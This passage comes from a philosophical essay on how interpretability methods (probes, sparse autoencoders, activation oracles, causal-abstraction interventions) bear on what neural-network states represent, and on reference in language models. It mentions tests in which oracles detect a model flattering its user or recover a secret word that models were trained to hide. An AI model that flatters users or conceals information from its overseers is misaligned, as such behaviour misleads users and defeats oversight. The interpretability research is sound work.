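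The hidden states therefore carry information about the board under either set of labels. Changing the labels changes how much computation the interpretation requires, but the hidden states stay the same. The network has already done nearly all of that computation for "mine" and "theirs", whereas for "black" and "white" the probe has to combine whether a disc is "mine" or "theirs" with whose turn it is.

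The rules of the game also favour "mine" and "theirs". A legal move traps the opponent's discs, whichever colour they are, so a network that keeps track of ownership can use one procedure for both players. This is a reason to expect the later layers to use ownership, though a probe can't show that they do. (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also tested this with interventions.)

The example limits how far a theorist's interests can determine content. A spectator who wants to follow a game may well prefer the labels "black" and "white", and Egan could allow those labels as a gloss. But our interests don't explain why one labelling needs only a linear probe and the other doesn't. She could include this difference in the theory proper, as a fact about the mechanism and its correlations. A realist about content would reply that the difference is also a good reason to say the state represents ownership.

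Both labellings assume that the states are about discs on a board. A 2024 LessWrong post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how the network works out the state of the board and found many separate rules, each concerning a small part of it. The network may have no compact procedure for updating the position as a whole. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still had the same legal next moves as the real one. This suggests that the network's states distinguish positions partly by the moves they allow. A probe could still be accurate for every square, because its accuracy measures whether we can recover the board from the states, not how the network groups positions when predicting moves.

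### Two meanings of "feature"

A researcher who trains a probe has to choose a property beforehand, and the Othello case shows how easy it is to choose an awkward one. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids this choice. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state *x* as a sum of directions,

*x* ≈ *z*1*d*1 + *z*2*d*2 + … + *z*m*d*m,

where the list of directions is long but only a few of the coefficients *z* are above zero for any one state. For instance, if the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the autoencoder should describe the state (3, 3) as three times the last direction, because this uses one direction instead of two. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one recognizable property of the text.

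Researchers usually call what the autoencoder finds "features", but the word can mean either a property of the input, such as having a plural subject, or a direction in the space of activations. The property is a possible content, and the direction is a possible vehicle for it. Even careful papers use the word in both ways. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses it both for concepts that a network has learned and for what an autoencoder learns from the network's activations.

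If someone says "we found a feature for plural subjects", it is unclear how much they have found. The autoencoder produced a direction, and someone labeled it after judging that the texts in which it was most active had plural subjects in common. That label may be wrong even if the direction is useful, and the network may keep track of plural subjects in some other way.

### Readable labels for random networks

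An autoencoder may find tens of thousands of directions, so researchers typically use a language model to write the labels. To test each label, they give it to a language model along with texts in which certain words are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the direction. The score is roughly the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

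Heap and colleagues tested whether a high score shows that the labelled directions reflect something the network has learned. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For each model they trained autoencoders on several versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model after they replaced all its weights with random numbers on a similar scale;
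- the same, but with the original lists of numbers that encode each word;
- a control in which a word received new random numbers each time it occurred.

They trained most autoencoders on 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words) and scored a sample of 100 directions from each. The control scored close to 0.5, as expected. The smallest random models scored lower than their trained counterparts, but the gap narrowed as the models got larger, and for the largest model the curves for the random and trained versions overlapped.

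One of their examples suggests how a random network can score well. In a version of the network with random weights but the original word encodings, one direction was most active on the word "small". The automatic label described adjectives of size, or nouns for things described by size. That label would help someone guess which words activate the direction, but every top example contained the same word. Random layers can preserve differences between words without computing anything useful from them.

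By Harding's criteria, the random network carries information but doesn't use it to perform a language task, because it can't perform one. The label therefore has no successful performance to explain, so a readable label with a high score isn't an explanation by itself, even when it accurately describes what activates a direction.

Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something of interest in trained networks. In the random versions, directions tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these directions still had accurate labels. The average score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

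Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. They first made artificial hidden states from 3,200 known directions, with about twenty active at a time and some active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance in these states, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can reconstruct hidden states fairly well without recovering most of the directions that make them up.

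Nobody knows the true directions in the hidden states of real language models. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they kept some parts at or near random values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Constrained to random values |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from individual directions | 0.72 | 0.69 |
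| Making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is slightly less damaging than it looks because, in one constrained version, each direction could still turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves room for learning. But the results show that good scores don't identify one correct set of directions. Gate P had two good descriptions because we could group its voltages in two ways, and a network's hidden states seem to allow many more groupings. In Egan's terms, the scores don't determine the realization function, so we may be labelling directions that make no particular difference to the network.

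### Models that describe hidden states in words

An autoencoder's label summarizes what activates a direction across many texts. Newer methods use a language model to describe a particular hidden state. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original model's activations. They insert the activations into a prompt in place of some words and add a question, such as whether the text is positive about a film. The roughly one million training examples included yes-or-no questions about texts, questions about the instructions a model had received, and requests to predict nearby words.

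Researchers can test a describing model only on questions whose answers they already know, and the easiest ones concern the text that produced the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows why these questions are a poor test. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a fine-tuned describing model averaged 64% when given activations from Llama, and the same language model without that training also averaged 64% when given only the text. Li and colleagues could also reconstruct much of the text from the activations and answer many of the questions from the reconstruction. A describing model could therefore succeed by recovering the text and using its own knowledge, without revealing anything about what the original model had worked out.

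To separate the two sources of knowledge, they trained models on biographies of invented people and asked six questions about each person, on topics such as their country or favourite food.

| Which model had learned the facts | Accuracy of the fine-tuned describing model |
|---|---|
| Only the model it was describing | 0% on all six questions |
| Both models | 15% to 33% |
| Only the describing model | 12% to 45% |

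The last row is the most revealing because its activations came from a model that knew nothing about these people, so an accurate description would not have included the answers. Guessing may account for part of the score, because each question in the larger set of biographies had at most ten possible answers. But the describing model was clearly attributing facts it had learned itself to the other model. This is a more serious form of the flexible probe problem, because a language model contains far more knowledge than a small probe could.

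Karvonen and colleagues chose tests that reduce this problem. In one, they used twenty models, each trained by other researchers to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word didn't occur in the text, and the oracle had no training on activations from these models. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. The oracles could also recover some biographical facts that a model had learned through fine-tuning. The failure on invented people therefore doesn't apply to every describing model, although the oracle still got most of the secret words wrong.

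Their successors are better but still unreliable. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on questions about what a model was going to write next that were hard to answer from the text so far. With this and other changes, the average score on their tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores 0. They report that the oracles still often invent details. On the secret-word task, an oracle gave the right answer 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only answers that at least eight attempts agreed on, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer.

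An oracle's wrong answer doesn't show that the information is missing from the activation. In a test of whether a model was flattering its user, one oracle nearly always answered "no", so its accuracy was 50%. Yet the probability it gave to "yes" tended to be higher when "yes" was correct than when it wasn't, and a score based on those probabilities was 0.83. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore distinguishes the information in an activation from an oracle's ability to put it into words.

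### Whether a fluent description meets the criteria

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that doesn't need a known answer. One copy of a language model describes a hidden state in words, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The reconstructions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the hidden states before this training and 60% to 80% by the end.

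A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the hidden state, but the words may not mean what they seem to mean, because the two models could develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

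Yet many of the individual statements were false. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more reliable than those that didn't. The rate of false statements stayed about the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these statements against the text, but they had no such check for statements about what the model believed or intended, which is what researchers most want to know.

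These descriptions therefore meet the information criterion as a whole, but not sentence by sentence. Showing that they meet the use criterion takes an intervention, and the researchers tried a few. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They then converted the original and edited descriptions into activations and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is some evidence of use, but Harding's test would keep other properties fixed, and this one did not.

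A false description, like a probe's mistake, doesn't by itself show misrepresentation, because the error could lie in either the hidden state or the describing model. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its hidden states suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began to reply. This reading is plausible because the researchers later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. If it is right, the hidden state misrepresented the user and the describing model reported that state correctly. Harding's test would be to change the state so that it no longer indicated a Russian speaker, with everything else unchanged, and see whether the model then answered in English.

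## Intervention experiments: testing whether a network carries out an interpreted algorithm

In Harding's test of use, researchers change one property of a hidden state and check whether the network's performance gets worse. If they have a hypothesis about the network's whole algorithm, they can run a stricter test, because the hypothesis predicts the network's exact output after each change.

The theory behind these tests is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables and changing the matching hidden state in the network lead to the same output. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard state a condition that we can write as

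τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*)).

*L* is the network, *i* is an intervention on it and *H* is the algorithm. The mapping ω turns the intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. In Egan's terms, τ is a realization function, because it groups physical states into computational ones.

### One interchange intervention

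Suppose a network takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their sum. We hypothesize that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then *S* + *c*. For a base input of (1, 2, 3), *S* is 3 and the output is 6. For a source input of (4, 5, 6), *S* is 9 and the output is 15.

In an *interchange intervention*, we run the network on the source and copy the hidden state that we think holds *S*. We then run the network on the base and replace the original state with the copy. If the hypothesis is right, the network adds 9 to the base's *c* and outputs 12, which is not its normal output for either input. An output of 6 would suggest that later steps don't use the copied state, and 15 would suggest that the state already holds the whole sum.

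A single result of 12 is still weak evidence. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so we would also get 12 if the copied state held *b* + *c* or *a* + *c* and the network then added the remaining number. A second source, (7, 5, 4), distinguishes these possibilities.

| What the copied state holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (7, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
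| *a* + *b* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 10 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 13 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the usual aim as approximate abstraction and uses this proportion to measure how close the approximation is.

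### Finding the state to copy

The network may hold *S* in a weighted combination of activations rather than in a particular neuron or group of neurons. Suppose a layer of our network has two activations, *x* = 3*S* − 4*c* and *y* = 4*S* + 3*c*, and the output is (7*y* − *x*)/25. Each activation depends on both *S* and *c*. To change only *S*, we can recover *S* as (3*x* + 4*y*)/25 and *c* as (3*y* − 4*x*)/25, replace the value of *S*, and convert the new *S* and the original *c* back into activations.

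| What we copy into the base run | *x* | *y* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | 21 | 6 |
| *x* only | 3 | 21 | 5.76 |
| *y* only | −3 | 54 | 15.24 |
| *x* and *y* | 3 | 54 | 15 |
| The value of *S* | 15 | 45 | 12 |

The network computes *S*, but no choice of whole neurons gives 12. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that this is why researchers often search over directions in the space of activations instead of individual neurons. Their usual method is *distributed alignment search*. They keep the network's weights fixed and train a rotation of its hidden states so that swaps along the chosen directions make the network give the outputs the algorithm predicts. They then measure accuracy on pairs they didn't use in training.

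The search resembles training a probe, but a probe has to predict the value of *S* by itself, whereas here the network's own later layers have to respond to the changed value.

### How an algorithm gives a hidden state its content

Geiger, Harding and Icard's main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. A natural algorithm has three steps. *B*1 records whether the first pair matches, *B*2 records whether the second pair matches, and the last step compares the two.

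They describe a small hand-built network in which *B*1 corresponds to two neurons. One computes how much the first input exceeds the second, the other computes the reverse, and both replace negative results with 0. The two activations are equal only when the inputs match. In a network trained on the task, earlier work by Geiger and colleagues found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables like this, but the algorithm did match the trained network after a rotation.

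Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that such a match is what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. Before checking for the match, we may redescribe the network's hidden states in new coordinates and group those coordinates into the algorithm's variables. They also use the match to explain how intermediate states get their contents. Suppose the second pair of inputs represents two faces and the output represents "alike" or "not alike". *B*2 then represents whether the faces have the same expression, because of its causes and effects. The hidden state that matches *B*2 inherits this content.

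*B*2 meets Harding's three criteria. It varies with whether the faces match, and the algorithm needs it to get the right answer. It can also be wrong, for example if an experimenter sets it to "different" while both faces are smiling.

This account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have contents. If we replaced the faces with arrows coded by the same numbers, every intervention would have the same result. The experiment can therefore justify saying that a state records whether two inputs match. We still have to specify what the inputs stand for, as with the tokens in modular addition, so the experiment accounts for only part of the bridging role of content.

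The account of error also needs a reason to prefer one algorithm over another that fits the network better. Suppose a trained network follows the algorithm except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. Its hidden state seems to misrepresent this pair, but the state would be correct under a second algorithm that has the exception built in and describes the network perfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons to prefer the first algorithm. A larger system may treat the answer as an error and correct it, and simpler algorithms may predict more.

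Both are good reasons, but neither comes from interchange accuracy, which favours the algorithm with the exception. The badly cut gear raised the same problem, since a list with one altered line predicted every movement. In the extreme case, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions, any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, and that interpretation is perfectly accurate but explains nothing.

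### A circuit that ignores one of its own states

Another circuit for the same task shows why interventions are useful and how an overly permissive mapping can undermine them. The circuit has two parts. The first compares the first pair of inputs, and the second computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The circuit outputs the second part's answer and never uses the first part's result.

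A probe could easily read the first comparison from this circuit. But if we change only the first part, the output stays the same, which shows that the circuit doesn't use it.

We can still map the three-step algorithm onto the circuit. The second part's value indicates whether the two pairs are alike, so we can compare it with the first part's value to work out whether the second pair matches, and call the result *B*2. The circuit then implements the algorithm in Geiger, Harding and Icard's sense. But to make the circuit behave as if the first pair matched, we have to fix the first part's value and replace the second part's rule with one that compares only the second pair. This is closer to rebuilding the circuit than to changing one of its states. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the strong intuition that the circuit doesn't really implement the algorithm.

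### When any mapping is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, provided that the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They consider the usual interventions, which copy values that some input would produce.

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
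2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer is the network's clear first choice for at least one hidden state.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption matters because the mapping has to recover every variable of the algorithm from the hidden state. If a layer of our adding network held only *a* and *b* + *c*, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) would produce the same state. No mapping could then recover *a* + *b*, which is 3 for the first input and 4 for the second. But the differences between states can be tiny. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly produce different hidden states for different inputs. They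 also tested 1.28 million inputs on one of their small trained networks and found no two identical hidden states.

The proof constructs a mapping that gives the hidden states new coordinates, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. One coordinate can then serve as *S*, whatever the network computes. When we replace this coordinate with its value from the source, we usually get a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The mapping must convert this combination back into a hidden state, and the proof lets us choose one that makes the later layers output 12. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

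The network gives the predicted answer because we used the algorithm to decide which state to put it in. We did the same thing when we wrote a table assigning a sum to each of the twenty-five stops on an output wheel.

Sutter and colleagues also trained mappings, because a proof that such a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Their non-linear mappings were small neural networks in which every step could be reversed. In one task, a language model had to complete a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm's only internal variable was the order in which the names appeared. The team used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and the two smallest never learned the task.

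| Network | Does it solve the task? | Interchange accuracy with a non-linear mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained to compare pairs | Yes | Nearly perfect at every layer |
| The same network before training | No | Over 80% |
| Pythia models before training | No | 100% |
| Largest Pythia model before training, tested on new names | No | Low |
| Largest Pythia model after training, tested on new names | Yes | Perfect |

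The theorem does not cover the untrained networks, because they don't solve the task. The results on these networks are a bigger problem for the method than the theorem is, because there is no successful performance for the algorithm to explain. The mapping has learned the task, and its answers are output through the network. Heap and colleagues found something similar when sparse autoencoders produced readable labels for random networks. Many researchers had expected interventions to avoid this problem.

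In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one of two algorithms, so they knew which was correct. The task was to decide, given three pairs, whether the middle pair matches and at least one other pair does too. One algorithm checks the middle pair together with each of the others, then determines whether either check succeeded. The other checks the middle pair alone, checks whether either of the others matches, and combines the two results. With linear mappings, the correct algorithm scored almost perfectly and the wrong one about 0.75 or 0.65. With non-linear mappings, both scored almost perfectly, whichever one the network had learned.

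Alignment failed for one algorithm, which required the network to store a full copy of the first input. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing, even with a non-linear mapping. The mapping could fit 1,000 training examples but not the full set, so Sutter and colleagues think it was probably too small. If so, a failed alignment may only show that the mapping wasn't flexible enough.

### Stones, networks and direct interpretation

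Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a cruder version of this problem. They argued that if implementing a computation only requires a mapping, almost any object implements almost any computation. Suppose a stone in the sun warms from 10 to 13 degrees in four stages. We can label the stages "read 2", "read 3", "add" and "write 5", and say that the stone has added 2 and 3.

An obvious objection is that the stone would have warmed in the same way if we had asked for the sum of 2 and 4. So David Chalmers required that the object's parts correspond to parts of the computation and affect one another in corresponding ways. This requirement excludes the stone but not Sutter and colleagues' mappings, which correctly predict what the network will do after every permitted change. Their theorem is narrower than Putnam's and Searle's claim in one respect, because it applies only to networks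 that already give the right answers.

Egan's demand for a direct interpretation doesn't exclude Sutter and colleagues' mappings either, because it applies only to the interpretation function. The problem with these mappings arises earlier, in the realization function. Their theorem shows that absurd ways of sorting a network's states can pass a causal test just as sensible ones can.

She therefore has to require that both functions be direct. To keep the algorithm in the theory proper, she has to base the realization function on facts about the network, not just on the theorist's purposes.

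### Simple mappings

Most researchers restrict the mapping to linear ones, such as rotations. The choice of mapping is also an assumption about how networks encode information.

| Mapping | What it assumes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | Each variable has neurons of its own | It misses variables that share neurons |
| Linear | Each variable has directions of its own | It misses variables with a curved or more complicated encoding |
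| Unrestricted | Nothing about the encoding | It can fit algorithms that the network doesn't use |

Accuracy with linear mappings does seem to depend on what a network has learned. For the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a linear mapping rose during training, roughly as the model's performance improved, whereas accuracy with an eight-layer non-linear mapping was nearly perfect from the start. Linear mappings also identified the correct algorithm in the experiment with three pairs. But Sutter and colleagues had trained those networks to keep each variable in its own neurons, which made the test easy for a simple mapping.

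A linear mapping may also fail to find a variable that the network really encodes. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks encoded each symbol as a direction and the symbol's position as the size of the activation along that direction. If a symbol occurred twice, one direction held both positions at different scales, and a linear mapping could not separate them.

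Linear mappings can give false positives too. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), they sometimes combine causally unrelated features that together imitate the variable the researchers are looking for. More flexible mappings make this more likely, and one made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Our adding network can illustrate this kind of trick. Suppose two activations, *w* and *u*, both hold *S*, but later steps use *w* and not *u*. The output is *w* + *c* + 2*v*, where *v* is a third activation that is always 0 in normal operation. We swap the component of the state along the direction in which *u* and *v* increase equally. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), *u* changes from 3 to 6 and *v* from 0 to 3, so the output is 3 + 3 + 6 = 12.

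This works for every pair of inputs, so a linear mapping reaches perfect accuracy. We would conclude that the diagonal direction holds the *S* that the network adds to *c*, even though neither *u* nor *v* contributes to its normal answers. Sutter and colleagues mention that Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues reported such illusions in 2024, and that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method.

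One way to detect the trick is to ask whether any input could produce the altered state. In the earlier example with *x* and *y*, the input (4, 5, 3) produces the altered state (15, 45). But no input makes *v* equal to 3. The construction in the theorem also relies on states that no input produces. This check would be harder to apply to a large network, where an altered state almost never exactly equals a natural one, so we would have to decide how close the two must be.

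### New inputs

Another reply is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to find it. When the names were new, the trained Pythia model passed this test and the untrained one failed. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should play a crucial part in these analyses.

The result depends on how new the inputs are. The untrained networks also scored 100% and over 80% on examples that the mapping had not seen in training, but the names in the Pythia experiment were familiar. A mapping that has only learned the task may therefore pass an easy test of generalization.

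Geiger, Harding and Icard accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem without restricting the definition of implementation. They agree that every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task, but deny that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should let us predict what the network will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after more training. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the three-step algorithm, the child should also be able to compare shapes and arrows once able to tell "up" from "down". Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear mappings to predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as judging whether a price falls within a range after the currency changes.

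This reply assumes that the network represents new inputs with the same variables as the old ones. When it doesn't, the algorithm may still correctly describe the network for a limited range of inputs, and the state then represents sameness only within that range. Llama's adder worked for sums about months, but the model failed at the same sums when they were written in modular notation.

I think Geiger, Harding and Icard are right to separate the two questions, but the separation has a cost.

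If every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task, then saying that a network implements one of them doesn't distinguish it from the others. We learn about the network only from how simple the mapping between it and the algorithm is, and how far that mapping generalizes. Egan similarly regards deviant interpretations as possible but not explanatory. Our interests determine which new inputs we care about, but whether a mapping predicts the network's behaviour on them is a fact about the network. Such facts could give Egan the directness that the realization function needs.

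### Evidence about causes and claims about content

Even with a well-chosen mapping, an intervention supports only certain conclusions. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) rank claims about networks on the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence |
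|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Probes |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Swapping or adding to hidden states |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, would a different hidden state have made it refuse? | Interventions plus assumptions about what stays fixed |

Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't justify a stronger one. For example, if changing a group of neurons makes a model refuse a request, the change is sufficient for refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the model needs those neurons to refuse, because other pathways may have the same effect.

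Joshi and colleagues examined 185 claims from 50 papers and found that 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method justified. Without the cases that rested only on conventional wording, such as "the circuit", the figure was 47%. Language models did most of the classification, and seven of them agreed only moderately. The study measured wording, so it doesn't show that the underlying findings were wrong or that the researchers intended the stronger reading.

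The classification puts "represents" and "encodes" on the highest rung, which is a useful warning to anyone who has only trained a probe. But a claim about what a state represents is not simply a stronger causal claim. Suppose every favourable text in our data is about films and every unfavourable one is about politics. Suppose also that when we copy part of a hidden state from a film review into a text about politics, the model continues more warmly. The copied state affects the output, but it may carry the tone, the topic or both. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic, which we can't tell apart unless one varies without the other.

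We could add favourable texts about politics and unfavourable film reviews. If the copied state makes the continuation more favourable whatever the topic, the model is using it as information about tone. Interventions can separate contents that usually occur together, as long as we can find or construct cases where one occurs without the other. This is an advance on decoding, because with a probe trained on the same texts we could detect both properties but not tell which one affects the continuation.

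The new cases are harder to interpret when a network's training never separated tone from topic. The network's response to an unfavourable film review shows how it generalizes. A philosopher who follows Neander and looks at what a system can detect may take this response as evidence of what the state represented all along. One who follows Shea and asks which property explained the success of past behaviour may find that tone and topic explained it equally well. Both theories can use the experiment's results, but the results don't show which theory is right.

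Iwan Williams and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that philosophers can help with such questions. For instance, researchers who separate vehicles from contents can ask which direction in a hidden state matters without assuming they know what it stands for. Williams and colleagues also question the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often find that one feature splits into several when they allow the autoencoder more directions, and they tend to treat this as a failure to find the real features. The paper suggests that different divisions may suit different aims, such as controlling a model's output or detecting deception, just as biologists study both cells and organs.

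Their pluralism doesn't justify mappings that would fit any algorithm. Describing an animal in terms of cells or organs tells us something about it that could have been false, whereas such a mapping doesn't. Williams and colleagues also recommend studying behaviour more carefully, including responses to unusual inputs and patterns of breakdown. This would help because two algorithms that agree on ordinary inputs may fail in different ways.

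Intervening on hidden states alone cannot settle a dispute about broad content, because physical duplicates such as Visua and Twin Visua would respond identically to every possible change to their internal states, on any of Joshi and colleagues' three rungs. So would two identical copies of a network that receive the same numbers from different sources, one from photographs of faces and the other from a program that draws faces.

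## Arguments about reference: what a language model's states are about

It is especially hard to tell what a language model's states are about, because a text-only model receives only a list of numbers, one for each token of text. When the text is "The capital of Poland is", the hidden state that leads the model to "Warsaw" might be about the word "Warsaw", about which words writers usually put next, or about the city. Showing that the state controls the answer isn't enough to determine which.

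Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model can learn only about text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, retells their thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replies to one speaker in place of the other. Nothing connects the octopus's signal for "coconut" to coconuts, so its messages seem to be about nothing beyond the signals. Anyone who thinks that a model's states are about the world has to explain what connects those states to it.

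### A river model and an office model

An invented case shows where the proposed answers differ. One set of texts describes rivers and another describes an office, and the two correspond token for token. Wherever the first has "Avon", the second has "Asha", and both words are represented by the same token number.

| Token number | River texts | Office texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avon | Asha |
| 2 | joins | assists |
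| 3 | Severn | Boris |

Two networks trained from the same starting weights on the same sequence of numbers end up with identical weights. Given tokens 1 and 2, both produce token 3. Like Visua and Twin Visua, they are duplicates in different surroundings, but their surroundings differ only in what people were writing about.

Suppose the Avon does join the Severn, but Asha really assists Carla and everyone in the office has written "Boris" by mistake. The same hidden state then leads one model to produce a true sentence and the other a false one. If the state is only about patterns among token numbers, it is accurate in both models. If it is about the written word "Severn" in one model and "Boris" in the other, its content is already broad, although it is still about text.

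### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word's history can connect it to the world. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who texts the same sentence. Luke knows of Peano only from one short article, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. Luke's message is false but still about Peano, even though his one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. The ants' tracks aren't about anybody. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the difference to Luke's community, whose use of the name goes back to Peano. A model trained on the same article got the name from the same community, so its word could refer to Peano even though the model has no experience of him.

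On this view, "Severn" refers to a river and "Boris" to a man, although identical networks produce the words. The office model's sentence is therefore false.

The main objection is that a language model may lack the intention that reference requires. Saul Kripke, whose account of names Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as those they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen think an implicit intention of the kind we attribute to small children may be enough, but they leave open whether a language model can have one. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey other replies in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because the model is built to continue past usage, and Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that models also seem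 to introduce new names, which have no past usage to continue or repeat, for example for parts of a picture they have just drawn in text characters.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to a model's words and not to its hidden states. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also hold that reference depends on a word's history, and not on how a network uses the word in its calculations. (They think the standard accounts of reference are too closely modelled on human beings to apply to language models; Mandelkern and Linzen disagree.) If Cappelen and Dever are right about what reference depends on, no experiment on hidden states could show that a model's "Peano" refers to Peano. We could also know what the word refers to without knowing which hidden state, if any, is about him.

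### Roles inside the network

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill look for meaning in the relations among a model's internal states. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they point out that a country's postage stamps could be made of clear glass, too small to see or larger than a house. These things would be stamps because of how they relate to other things, such as letters and delivery. They argue that a model that has learned how these concepts relate has learned an important part of what "stamp" means. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, they cite as evidence studies in which the arrangement of a model's word vectors correlates with people's ratings of how concepts are related.

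Contents of this kind are narrow, since duplicates share all their internal relations, and this is the main problem with them. "Severn" and "Boris" have the same role in the two networks, so their roles can't make one model's states about a river and the other's about a man, and nothing makes the office model's sentence false. The full vocabulary of English has a much richer pattern of relations than three tokens do, and perhaps only one subject matter fits it. Even then, we would need a reason to think that a state is about whatever its relations fit.

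The meaning of some words may consist entirely of the inferences they allow. "And," for example, doesn't name anything. Egan made a similar exception for arithmetic when she argued that theorists prefer broad contents. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) holds that even "and" is meaningless when a language model produces it.

### Training that selects for facts

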